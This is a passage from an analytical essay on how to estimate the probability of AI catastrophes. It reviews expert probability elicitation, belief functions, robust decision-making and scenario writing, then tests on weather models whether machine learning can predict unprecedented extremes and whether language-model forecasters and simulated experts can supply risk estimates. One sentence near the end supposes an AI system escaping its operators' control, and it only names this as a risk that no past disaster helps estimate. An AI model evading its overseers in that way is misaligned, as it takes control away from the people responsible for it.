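One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events. Car insurers can do this because last year's drivers resemble this year's. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons for AI, but we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but we have no such theory for AI and the society around it. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that people treat a judgement as more solid once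 it has a number attached. If two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, we would ask for their evidence before acting.

Their objection is partly political. A government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the free release of AI models, owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and an unexplained estimate of 10% isn't one. The critics don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel.

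The usual reply is that every decision implies a probability, whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion a year and halve the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The rule pays for itself if:

p × 0.5 × $10 trillion > $10 billion, or p > 0.2% a year

A government that rejects the rule because it costs too much is acting as if the risk were below 1 in 500 a year. If it refuses to estimate the risk, it still makes that judgement but hides it. Beard and colleagues likewise hold that nobody can prioritise dangers, or trade one off against another, without quantifying them.

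I̶t is a good reply to anyone who thinks governments can do without probabilities altogether, but it doesn't make the available ones any better.

The calculation above also requires an estimate of how much the rule would lower the risk, which p(doom) doesn't provide. An expert who says 10% may already be assuming that governments will act.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This is sensible, but it holds safety measures to a stricter standard than inaction, because nobody requires inaction to turn out well if the risk is high.

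### Belief and Plausibility

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would still use experts' probabilities but ask for more than one number. He imagines a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. The other three faces are hidden, so the chance of rolling a star could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six.

- Only one face in six certainly has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the degree 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
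- Only two faces are certainly blank, so a star remains possible to the degree 4/6. This is Plausibility.
- Someone who assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility represents ignorance, which a single probability conceals. For AI, an expert would divide a total of 1 between certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Then:

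Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

Lohn uses this to reinterpret the 250-fold disagreement of 2023.

| | C | N | I | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

With these invented figures, both groups see equally little evidence *for* a catastrophe and differ only over the evidence against one. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups thought this, and their stated reasons suggest that they did disagree about the evidence for a catastrophe. But nobody can tell from the probabilities alone, so he proposes that officials also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

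Combining several experts' probabilities is harder. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and 85% to no catastrophe, and another assigns 20% and 80%. Multiplying each of the first expert's figures by each of the second's gives four cases.

| | Second expert: catastrophe (0.20) | Second expert: none (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03 | 0.12 (conflict) |
| First expert: none (0.85) | 0.17 (conflict) | 0.68 |

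The conflicting cases add up to 0.29. Dempster's rule discards them and rescales the rest, so Belief is 0.03/(1 − 0.29), or 0.042. No ignorance remains, so Plausibility is also 0.042. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29, or 0.32.

If the experts had meant that they were ignorant about the rest, and had no evidence against a catastrophe, both rules would give a Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1. The same "15%" and "20%" can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32. This supports Lohn's case for asking experts what they mean, but the method depends heavily on their answers, which are no easier to check than a probability.

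The rules can also give absurd results. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh made the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. Suppose one doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%, while another is 99% certain of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. They agree only on the tumour, which gets a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards everything else and rescales that weight to 1, making the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule avoids this by assigning almost all the weight to ignorance, but its answer depends on the order in which the analyst combines the experts. If a third expert, split evenly between catastrophe and none, joins the two experts above, Belief is 0.16 when the third expert is added last and 0.115 when the second is added last.

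Both rules also assume independent evidence. If ten experts each say 20% for and 80% against, Dempster's rule multiplies their odds of 1 to 4 together, giving a probability of about 1 in a million. That would make sense if each expert had made a separate discovery, but not if all ten had read the same articles, which is closer to how people form opinions about AI. For shared evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging that would keep the combined estimate at 20%.

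Lohn acknowledges that these strange and varied results are an important shortcoming. He says he is moving away from probability mainly to help people think and talk about risk more clearly, rather than to improve accuracy. His two questions achieve much of that clarity without any combination rule.

### Bounds and robust decisions

Probability bounds are a simpler way to express ignorance. The analyst sets a lower and an upper limit for each quantity and works out the full range of possible results. Suppose two safeguards each fail 1 time in 100. If their failures are independent, they fail together 1 time in 10,000. An analyst who knows nothing about how the failures are related can say only that they fail together between never and 1 time in 100. A probability box is a pair of such bounds on a whole risk curve, with one curve that the true one can't go above and another that it can't go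 below.

Bounds are enough when both ends lead to the same decision. The $10 billion rule was worth its cost if the annual probability was above 0.2%, so a range of 0.5% to 5% justifies it. A range of 0.01% to 5% is too wide to decide, because it includes values on both sides of 0.2%.

In such cases an analyst can use robust decision making, which looks for a policy that does tolerably well across many futures without deciding how likely each one is. One version compares policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best choice would have. The table extends the earlier example with a stricter policy that costs $150 billion a year and removes 90% of the risk. Each total is the policy's cost plus the expected yearly loss.

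| Policy | Total if the risk is 0.01% a year | Total if the risk is 5% a year | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $1 billion | $500 billion | $300 billion |
| Safety rule | $10.5 billion | $260 billion | $60 billion |
| Strict limits | $150.1 billion | $200 billion | $149 billion |

The safety rule is never the best choice here, but it is never very far from it. The analyst can reach that conclusion without deciding which risk is the true one, but must still decide which risks to include. Adding a future with a 20% yearly risk raises the safety rule's largest regret to $660 billion and makes strict limits the better choice. Deciding whether 20% is too far-fetched to consider is itself a rough judgement of probability. Still, people may find it easier to agree on a range of futures than on a single number.

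### Writing the disasters down first

These methods all work only for disasters that someone has already thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the main obstacle for AI, and propose that one group write detailed stories of catastrophes while another estimates how likely and how costly each would be.

They take their model from terrorism insurance. The American government's terrorism insurance programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It scatters radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about 10 kilometres north-east. With that much detail, an insurer can look up which buildings and workers it covers in the area.

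For AI, an agency would write such a story, for instance about a terrorist who uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, would estimate its probability and losses. The agency would add these to the estimates for events that have already happened, publish the story and the numbers, and begin another story. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers and underwriters independent. Writers who also set the probabilities might well come to believe their own stories.

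Their formal model follows an account that changes gradually and occasionally takes a sudden loss:

X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N)

Here α is a steady trend, σw(t) is ordinary random variation, and each *Z* is the loss from one of the *N* catastrophes up to time *t*. If catastrophes occur at an average rate of λ a year and the average loss from each is ξ, the expected annual loss is λξ. Carpenter and colleagues divide the total risk into events that have happened, events that someone has imagined, and events that nobody has imagined. Each story moves an event from the third group to the second.

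The model shows what an analyst loses by not speculating. If such an analyst takes account of an imagined risk only to a degree π, between 0 and 1, the error is:

(π − 1) × λξ

For the trillion-dollar hazard in the first section, where λξ is $1 billion a year, an analyst with π = 0.2 underestimates the risk by $800 million a year.

This result depends on the underwriters being right on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the estimated losses, but assume that these cancel out. If a vivid story led underwriters to overestimate λξ tenfold, speculation would overstate the risk by $9 billion, a much larger error than the one it was meant to correct. The paper does discuss anxious underwriters. It also warns that analysts who have imagined many disasters may underestimate the risk because they forget how many others they haven't thought of.

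The model also assumes that the average loss is finite, which rules out the heaviest tails. It further assumes that catastrophes arrive at a constant rate, which is hard to reconcile with how fast AI is changing.

The terrorism exercise is a precedent for only half of the proposal, because insurers estimate how much an attack would cost but not how likely it is. Underwriters can estimate the cost from records of buildings, wages and medical bills. To estimate the likelihood, they would have little more to go on than the experts in the surveys. Detailed scenarios make this harder, because each added detail makes a scenario less probable but easier to picture. A bombing at a specified corner and hour has almost no chance of happening, so underwriters would have to estimate the chance of any broadly similar attack and decide for themselves how broad that class should be.

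## Can machine learning predict extremes absent from its training data?

An underwriter pricing an unprecedented disaster has almost no evidence to use. A machine-learning program can draw on far more data than any underwriter, but those data don't include the disaster either. Weather forecasting offers the best measurements of how much that absence matters, because researchers can check millions of forecasts a year and temperature records keep being broken.

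### What training rewards

To train a predictor, developers usually adjust its internal numbers until the average error on past data is as small as possible. Rare events have little effect on an average. Suppose a temperature forecast is off by 1°C on ordinary days and by 10°C on extreme days, and 1 day in 10,000 is extreme. The average squared error is:

0.9999 × 1² + 0.0001 × 10² ≈ 1.01

Extreme days contribute about 1% of the total. Forecasting them perfectly would improve the score no more than reducing the error on ordinary days from 1°C to 0.995°C. Giving extreme days a weight of 100 would raise their share to about half, but an event that never occurs in the data contributes nothing, whatever its weight.

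Minimising squared error also keeps forecasts close to the average. Suppose the same weather pattern leads to 35°C nine times in ten and 45°C once in ten. The single forecast with the smallest average squared error is the mean, 36°C, which is 9°C too low on days that reach 45°C.

Outside the range of the data, training barely constrains a flexible model. Take two formulas:

f(x) = x

g(x) = x + c × (the amount by which x exceeds 10)²

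If every *x* in the data is below 10, both formulas fit equally well for any value of *c*. At *x* = 20, the first gives 20, while the second gives 120 if *c* is 1 and −80 if *c* is −1. A neural network has far more freedom in how it extends beyond the data, and its design and training procedure determine which extension the developer gets. A physics-based weather model has less freedom because the same equations of motion apply to record storms and ordinary ones.

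### Removing the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested extrapolation directly. They trained 25 copies of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on weather from 1979 to 2015, with five copies for each of five versions of the data. They then used these copies to forecast 20 Category 5 cyclones, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023. Lower central pressure means a stronger cyclone, and the central pressure of all 20 fell below 970 hectopascals (hPa).

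| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
| All Category 3 to 5 cyclones | Far too weak, with pressure barely below 980 hPa |
| Category 3 to 5 cyclones in one ocean (two versions) | All storms in that ocean strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa |

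When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in their training data, the copies trained without any strong cyclones predicted that it would weaken. The usual tests would have missed this problem, because these copies were as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones.

Copies trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean could generalize from those in other oceans. In the western Pacific, they matched the fully trained copies on 3 of 13 storms. Similarity in a single measurement wasn't enough, however. Storms outside the tropics didn't help, even though they reach equally low pressures and many remained in the data. Sun and colleagues think this is because those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones get it from condensing water vapour.

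A real storm gave a similar result. In April 2024, 60 mm of rain fell around Dubai in 12 hours. The previous maximum since 1979 was 33 mm. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that the AI model GraphCast forecast 55 mm five days ahead, while another model, FuXi, forecast less than 33 mm. They found many similar storms with as much rain elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, and suggest that GraphCast had learned from them. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because they didn't retrain GraphCast without those storms.

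### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison. They divided the world's land into a grid and looked for weather in 2018 and 2020 that broke the local 1979–2017 record for that month. For 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can account for many of the heat records.

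Across all weather conditions, GraphCast, FuXi and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, mostly had smaller errors than the leading physics-based model, from the European weather centre ECMWF. But the physics-based model did better on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast range. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models' forecasts have something like a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data.

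Two studies in October 2026 disputed that conclusion. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the AI models in the comparison were trained on squared error, so they estimate the mean of the possible outcomes. The physics-based model simulates one possible outcome, which may be extreme. As in the 36°C example, a forecast of the mean will be too low on days that turn out to be extreme, even if the model extrapolates well.

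Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, which produce dozens of forecasts and so give a probability for each outcome. In three-day forecasts of record heat in 2022, the probabilities from two AI ensembles had 21% and 24% lower squared error than those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble in 39–45% of cases, compared with 9–21% for the AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble's probabilities were still less accurate than those of the AI ensembles.

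The choice of reference data had a large effect. ECMWF's two standard reconstructions of past weather contained about 623,000 and 796,000 cases of record heat in 2022, but had only 317,000 in common. Measured against weather-station thermometers, the AI ensembles still did better, but about half of the station records were hotter than all of their forecasts.

The second study, *Beyond the record* by Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), examined forecasts of extremes well beyond the old record. Four AI ensembles did 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble in two-day forecasts, on a score that covers both the chance and the severity of record heat. When the researchers counted only heat at least two standard deviations beyond the record (based on the year-to-year variation in a month's peak), the advantage was 55% to 62%. Results for wind were mixed.

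Much of that advantage came from days when nothing extreme happened. The physics-based ensemble predicted such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred, and the AI ensembles avoided many of these false alarms. In the 28 cases when such heat did occur, Google's WeatherNext 2, one of the best AI ensembles, had an 18% larger error than the physics-based ensemble. Judging forecasts only by the disasters that happened would unfairly reward a forecaster who always predicts disaster. Still, 28 cases, some probably from the same heatwave, are too few to show that AI can predict the worst heat.

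Tropical cyclones remain a weak point. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that WeatherNext 2 forecast cyclone locations better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but that its peak winds were still too weak. In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 journal articles and found that physics-based models still tended to be better at forecasting record-breaking events and the intensity of extremes. They left out preprints such as the October studies, and noted that almost all the tests on record-breaking events had used models trained on squared error.

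The newer ensembles narrow the gap, and for record heat they seem to reverse it. The result of the cyclone experiment still stands, because predicting a local record is a weaker test of extrapolation. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a model trained on the whole world has data from both. Neither October study retrained its models without the relevant extremes.

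### Why generated data can lack a heavy tail

Machine learning can also generate data. An analyst with a short record of losses might train a network on it and draw a million artificial losses, hoping that some will be larger than any in the record. Such a network, G, turns random noise *z* into an output G(z). If its slope never exceeds some number L, then:

|G(z)| ≤ |G(0)| + L|z|

P(|G(z)| > x) ≤ P(|z| > (x − |G(0)|)/L)

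*On some theoretical limitations of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Oriol, 2021) explains that neural networks generally have bounded slopes by design, because steep slopes make training unstable. With a bounded slope, a network's output grows at most in proportion to the noise it receives. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the chance of a very large output falls as fast as the tail of a normal curve, so the output can't have a heavy tail.

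Suppose the true chance of a loss above *x* million dollars is 1/*x*, and a network has a maximum slope of 40 and outputs zero when the noise is zero.

| Loss above | True chance | Highest chance the network can give |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 80 |
| $200 million | 1 in 200 | about 1 in 1.7 million |
| $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | less than 1 in 10¹³⁷ |

If the data contain few losses above $100 million, the network can fit the data well and still give a billion-dollar loss almost no probability. A steeper network would only raise the loss at which the probability becomes negligible. If the input noise is bounded, the output is too. *Pareto GAN* (Huster, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) reports that a network trained with bounded noise on heavy-tailed data produced only outputs between −15 and 15.

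Diffusion models, which turn noise into data in many small steps, have a similar problem in practice. *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models* (2024) reports experiments in which standard versions failed to reproduce heavy tails even after careful tuning.

One remedy is to start with heavy-tailed noise. *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models* replaces normal noise with noise from a Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a parameter that controls how heavy its tails are. *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion with Denoising Lévy Probabilistic Models* (2024) instead adds heavy-tailed noise at every step. Another remedy is to add a final layer that stretches large outputs, using extreme value theory:

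output = σ(e^(ξy) − 1)/ξ

If *y* has an exponential distribution, the output follows the generalised Pareto distribution described earlier, with scale σ and tail index ξ. This layer gets steeper without limit as *y* grows, so the argument above no longer applies.

Someone must still choose the tail index or estimate it from the few large events on record, with the difficulties described earlier. A generator can produce a million realistic losses for any tail index, but those losses provide no evidence about which index is right. *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (2026) reports that researchers have also begun to keep normally distributed noise and change other parts of the generator, but no design can recover information that is missing from the data.

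Generators can still be useful slightly beyond their training data. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues built one for rainstorms in south-east Texas (*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, 2026). They withheld the 96 most extreme stretches of storm data from training, including Hurricane Harvey, then gave the generator the opening hours of each and instructed it to produce extreme storms. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the generated storms were within a factor of 1.25 of both its true duration and its true peak intensity.

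The generator extrapolated better than FourCastNet, but only after the researchers told it to produce an extreme storm. Its output therefore shows what such a storm could look like, not how often one will occur. Tsao and colleagues say that generated storms should count as scenarios rather than extra years of record. Engineers can use them to test a flood barrier, but not to estimate whether a storm that severe occurs on average once in 100 years or once in 10,000.

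### Faster simulators and guided searches

Machine learning is more dependable when it works alongside a simulator that analysts already trust. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, wanted to know how often extreme heatwaves occur in PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model. They trained a fast AI substitute on 100 simulated years, then combined it with a version of splitting, the method that reaches a rare event in stages:

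1. PlaSim simulates 400 summers side by side.
2. At intervals, the AI substitute forecasts which of them are heading for a heatwave.
3. The program copies the promising summers, drops others, and keeps track of the weights needed to correct for this.
4. PlaSim continues the simulation from there.

This method gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while an ordinary simulation of 400 summers was accurate only up to about once in 50 years. For some of the rarest heatwaves, it needed less than a hundredth of the computation. A simpler version of splitting, which copied whichever summers were already hot, produced no heatwaves much rarer than once in a century, giving the false impression that heatwaves could get no worse.

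The AI substitute alone got the frequencies wrong even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade. It was still good enough to rank the summers, and PlaSim simulated every heatwave in the final count. A bad ranking would waste computing time without biasing the estimate. Lancelin and colleagues add that their results describe PlaSim's climate and may not match the real one.

A guided search can also find a disaster without estimating its probability. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model that lets a computer trace how each small change in the starting conditions affects the outcome, and adjusted those conditions slightly to turn Fiona into a storm that followed a path like Hurricane Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. An emergency planner could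 plan for such a storm even though its probability is unknown.

Hybrid models combine learned patterns with physical laws. Messori and colleagues found that they gave some of the largest and most consistent improvements in forecasts of extremes. In one case, researchers fed large-scale forecasts from Pangu-Weather into a detailed physics-based model of northern China. This extended the lead time of useful forecasts of the heaviest rain in the July 2023 floods from 3 days to 8.5 days.

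Adding a physical law to a network's training may achieve less. FourCastNet's cyclones broke a basic balance between wind and pressure about as badly when it was trained with strong cyclones as when it was trained without them, so enforcing that balance might not have fixed its forecasts. Sun and colleagues thought it more promising to generate strong storms with physics-based models and add them to the training data.

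Even the AI weather models that now outperform physics-based models depend on them. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that physics-based models help produce the historical data that AI weather models train on, and usually the starting conditions for each forecast. If the physics-based models got worse, the AI models would too.

### Without a simulator or equations

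Analysts of AI catastrophe have no trusted simulator or governing equations, so they have no source of realistic catastrophes to add to the training data and no way to check the frequencies that a fast substitute gives. A network trained on records of AI incidents would learn mostly about common ones, such as fraud and bad advice. It might predict those very well, but this would be little evidence of how well it would predict a catastrophe. FourCastNet's scores stayed normal even when strong cyclones were removed from its training data.

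A more hopeful possibility is that a network could learn about AI catastrophes from epidemics, power cuts and financial crashes, as FourCastNet learned about Atlantic cyclones from Pacific ones. The cyclone experiment suggests that this works only when the mechanism is the same. An AI-assisted pathogen, once spreading, shares its mechanism with past epidemics, but no past disaster is known to share one with an AI system escaping its operators' control. A network trained on power cuts and financial crashes would still produce an estimate of that risk, but nobody could tell whether the estimate was meaningful.

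The October studies also show that such questions take a lot of evidence to settle. Researchers had hundreds of thousands of local heat records for a single year, but their conclusions still depended on whether they compared single forecasts or ensembles and on which reconstruction of the weather they used. Forecasts of AI catastrophes can't be checked this way because there are no outcomes to compare them with.

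Some later steps, such as the failure of a power grid, do have trusted simulators. Analysts could use a fast substitute for the simulator to search for combinations of faults that an AI-assisted attacker might exploit, then confirm them with the full simulator.

A developer can also use an AI model as its own simulator, running it as often as the budget allows. If testers lack the score that splitting requires, a small network might learn to predict which half-finished tasks are likely to go wrong, and the developer could then restart the AI model itself many times from those points. As with PlaSim, a poor prediction would slow the search without biasing the count of failures. But the count would apply only to the simulated users, tools and attackers in the test, and a developer can't rerun the real ones.

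## Can language models supply the risk estimates?

A language model will produce a number for almost any question, even when there are no past cases, trusted simulator or willing expert to consult. Analysts could use one to forecast events, to replace the experts who supply a risk model's numbers, or to simulate traders, hackers or officials by running many copies. Most of the evidence of skill comes from forecasting, where researchers can compare predictions with outcomes after a few months.

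### Level with the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 extinction tournament, also runs ForecastBench, a test of AI systems on questions about the future. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

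The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters then led the best language models by 0.017 points, or about a year of AI progress. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up. The best of these, from the company Cassi AI, combined several language models with searches for recent information. It scored worse than the superforecasters, but if it were equally accurate, it would still score at least this much worse by chance 41% of the time.

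The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the newest AI systems have answered none of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison measures AI systems against superforecasters' performance at a single point in time. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute concedes that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

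The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by giving professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the top ten bots scored against the professionals, on a scale where zero is a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
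| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from a tie, although four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a seasonal contest open to humans and machines. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The best AI systems are therefore about as good as the best people on questions of this kind.

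Some of that skill may come from copying market prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that forecasters answering ForecastBench's market questions, which come from prediction markets and similar sites, receive the current market price with each question. By August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters tested, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten that price. An AI system that copied it would therefore have done very well. There is no deep, informed market on whether AI will enable a pandemic, so an AI system would have no good price to copy for that question.

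### Why the scores say little about 1 in 10,000

If an event's true probability is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the forecaster's expected Brier score is worse than a perfect forecaster's by:

(q − p)²

For rare events, this penalty is tiny even when the forecast is badly wrong.

| True probability | Forecast | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.0001 |
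| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0000008 |
| 1 in 10,000 | never | 0.00000001 |

Overstating a rare risk a hundredfold worsens a Brier score only a hundredth as much as saying 60% when the true probability is 50%. A forecaster could make that mistake on every rare event and still score as well as the superforecasters. A company that tunes its system to improve its Brier score therefore has almost no incentive to fix such errors, much as the weather models in the previous section would have gained little from forecasting extremes.

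The way AI systems reach their forecasts is another reason to doubt their estimates of catastrophic risk. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says that the systems' main advantage is speed. In half an hour, a system can do research that would take him a week, so it can base nearly every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files. No such records exist for a catastrophe without precedent, so a forecast of one has to rely on judgement.

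Risk models also rely on answers to conditional questions. SaferAI's experts, for example, had to estimate how many criminals would attempt an attack if AI could solve a given task. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* recounts that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

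A policymaker may want to know what effect a policy would have, which a conditional forecast may not show. Suppose AI companies adopt a safety rule mainly in years when their models look dangerous. Accidents could then be more common in years with the rule, even if the rule prevents some. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

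Forecasts about AI itself have an especially poor record. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. Some experts reply that these errors should count as a single error, because AI's abilities tend to advance together. That would reflect better on the forecasters, but a risk estimate that relied on them would still have been too low in each of those years.

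### Nine people and five personas

SaferAI's cyber risk models provide the most detailed comparison so far between human experts and simulated ones. Murray and colleagues wrote descriptions of five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each of them. For every factor, the prompt gave the baseline and instructions to break a benchmark task into steps, judge how hard they were, make a first estimate, consider what its range implied, and give a final answer. The nine human experts made their estimates, discussed them in a workshop led by superforecasters, and estimated again. A second round didn't noticeably improve the simulated experts' answers, so SaferAI used only one round for them.

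Both groups estimated the scenario in which criminals demand a ransom from a small company.

| | Simulated experts compared with human experts |
|---|---|
| Probabilities, such as the chance of getting through a stage | Within 6% on average, and never more than 15% away |
| Quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage | Up to 70% lower |
| Increase in total risk due to AI | Much smaller, in some cases by more than a factor of ten |
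| Disagreement within the group | Smaller |
| Tail of the risk distribution as AI gets more capable | No clear pattern, whereas the humans' tail got heavier |

Because the factors are multiplied, the simulated experts' estimate of total risk can be far below the humans' even when the two groups closely agree on the probabilities. If the simulated experts put each of the three quantities (attackers, attempts and damage) 54% lower than the humans did, the product is 0.46³, or about a tenth, of the human figure. At 70% lower, it is about 1/37.

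That agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because both groups started from the same baseline and a probability can't rise above 100%, which left them little room to differ. Their estimates did differ on the number of attackers, which has no upper limit. A fair test would include a third forecaster who just repeats the baseline.

The difference in the tails matters most for catastrophic risk. Murray and colleagues rescaled the two groups' results to the same median and spread to compare their shapes. As the hypothetical AI improved, the humans' distribution stretched further towards very large losses, which makes sense because nobody has seen such an AI in use. The simulated experts were about equally uncertain at all capability levels, and least uncertain about the AI that existed at the time. An analyst who relied on the simulated experts would have greatly underestimated the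 chance that AI makes the worst outcomes far worse.

These results don't show that the humans were right. Their average lay above the middle half of their distribution, so a small share of very high estimates produced much of it. SaferAI also checked whether people whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they respect their colleagues' views. Some did so consistently and others hardly at all, and the simulated experts were even less consistent. The cautious machine estimates may have been closer to the truth, but no existing data could settle the question.

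Analysts can at least check the simulated experts' estimates for contradictions. The prompt included the assumption that an AI model able to solve a given task could also solve all the easier ones, so estimates of uplift should never fall as the tasks get harder. But for some factors, the simulated experts' estimates did fall. The human estimates of total risk rose steadily, perhaps because the humans saw all the tasks side by side.

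### Months or minutes

The argument for simulated experts is mostly practical. Collecting human experts' estimates for one scenario takes weeks or months, and SaferAI needed thousands of estimates to cover all nine scenarios. Much of that work would need repeating as AI models improve.

In the Delphi method, experts make estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) claims that language models can cut this work from months to minutes. The study ran simulated panels on three cybersecurity benchmarks and found their judgements well calibrated and in line with those of human experts. Benchmarks are useful for checking estimates because the real scores are known. But predicting a score is closer to what is in a language model's training data than predicting how many criminals will take up extortion, and SaferAI's simulated experts diverged from the human experts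 on questions of the second kind.

Speed also makes new kinds of checks possible. An analyst can ask a language model the same question with and without one piece of evidence and see how much the answer changes. A human expert who has seen the evidence can't forget it before answering again. A language model can also give an estimate for every combination of ten yes-or-no conditions, which is 1,024 questions and more than any panel would answer.

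Murray and colleagues argue that simulated experts only need to match human ones to be useful, because they are much cheaper. They expect the estimates to improve as language models do, and the Metaculus scores suggest how fast that can happen. Their test used a model from 2025, so it probably understates what a current one could do. But the forecasting systems improved on questions that resolve, where developers can see the systems' mistakes. For an unprecedented attack, there is no outcome to show developers that a simulated expert's estimate was too low.

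### Starting points for a statistical model

A safer approach is to use the language model's estimate as a Bayesian prior and update it with data. A good prior helps most when data are scarce.

Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, tried this on a medical problem: detecting urinary tract infections in people with dementia using sensors in their homes. Confirming whether someone had an infection required a urine test, and they had only 371 test results from 78 people. They described the task to a language model in 100 different wordings. For each wording, the model gave a best guess and a margin of uncertainty for how strongly each of ten measurements, such as night-time waking, would indicate an infection. An ordinary statistical model combined these guesses with the test results. It reached its best accuracy after about 15 days with test results, 220 days earlier in the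 study than without the guesses. The data were private, so the language model couldn't have memorised them.

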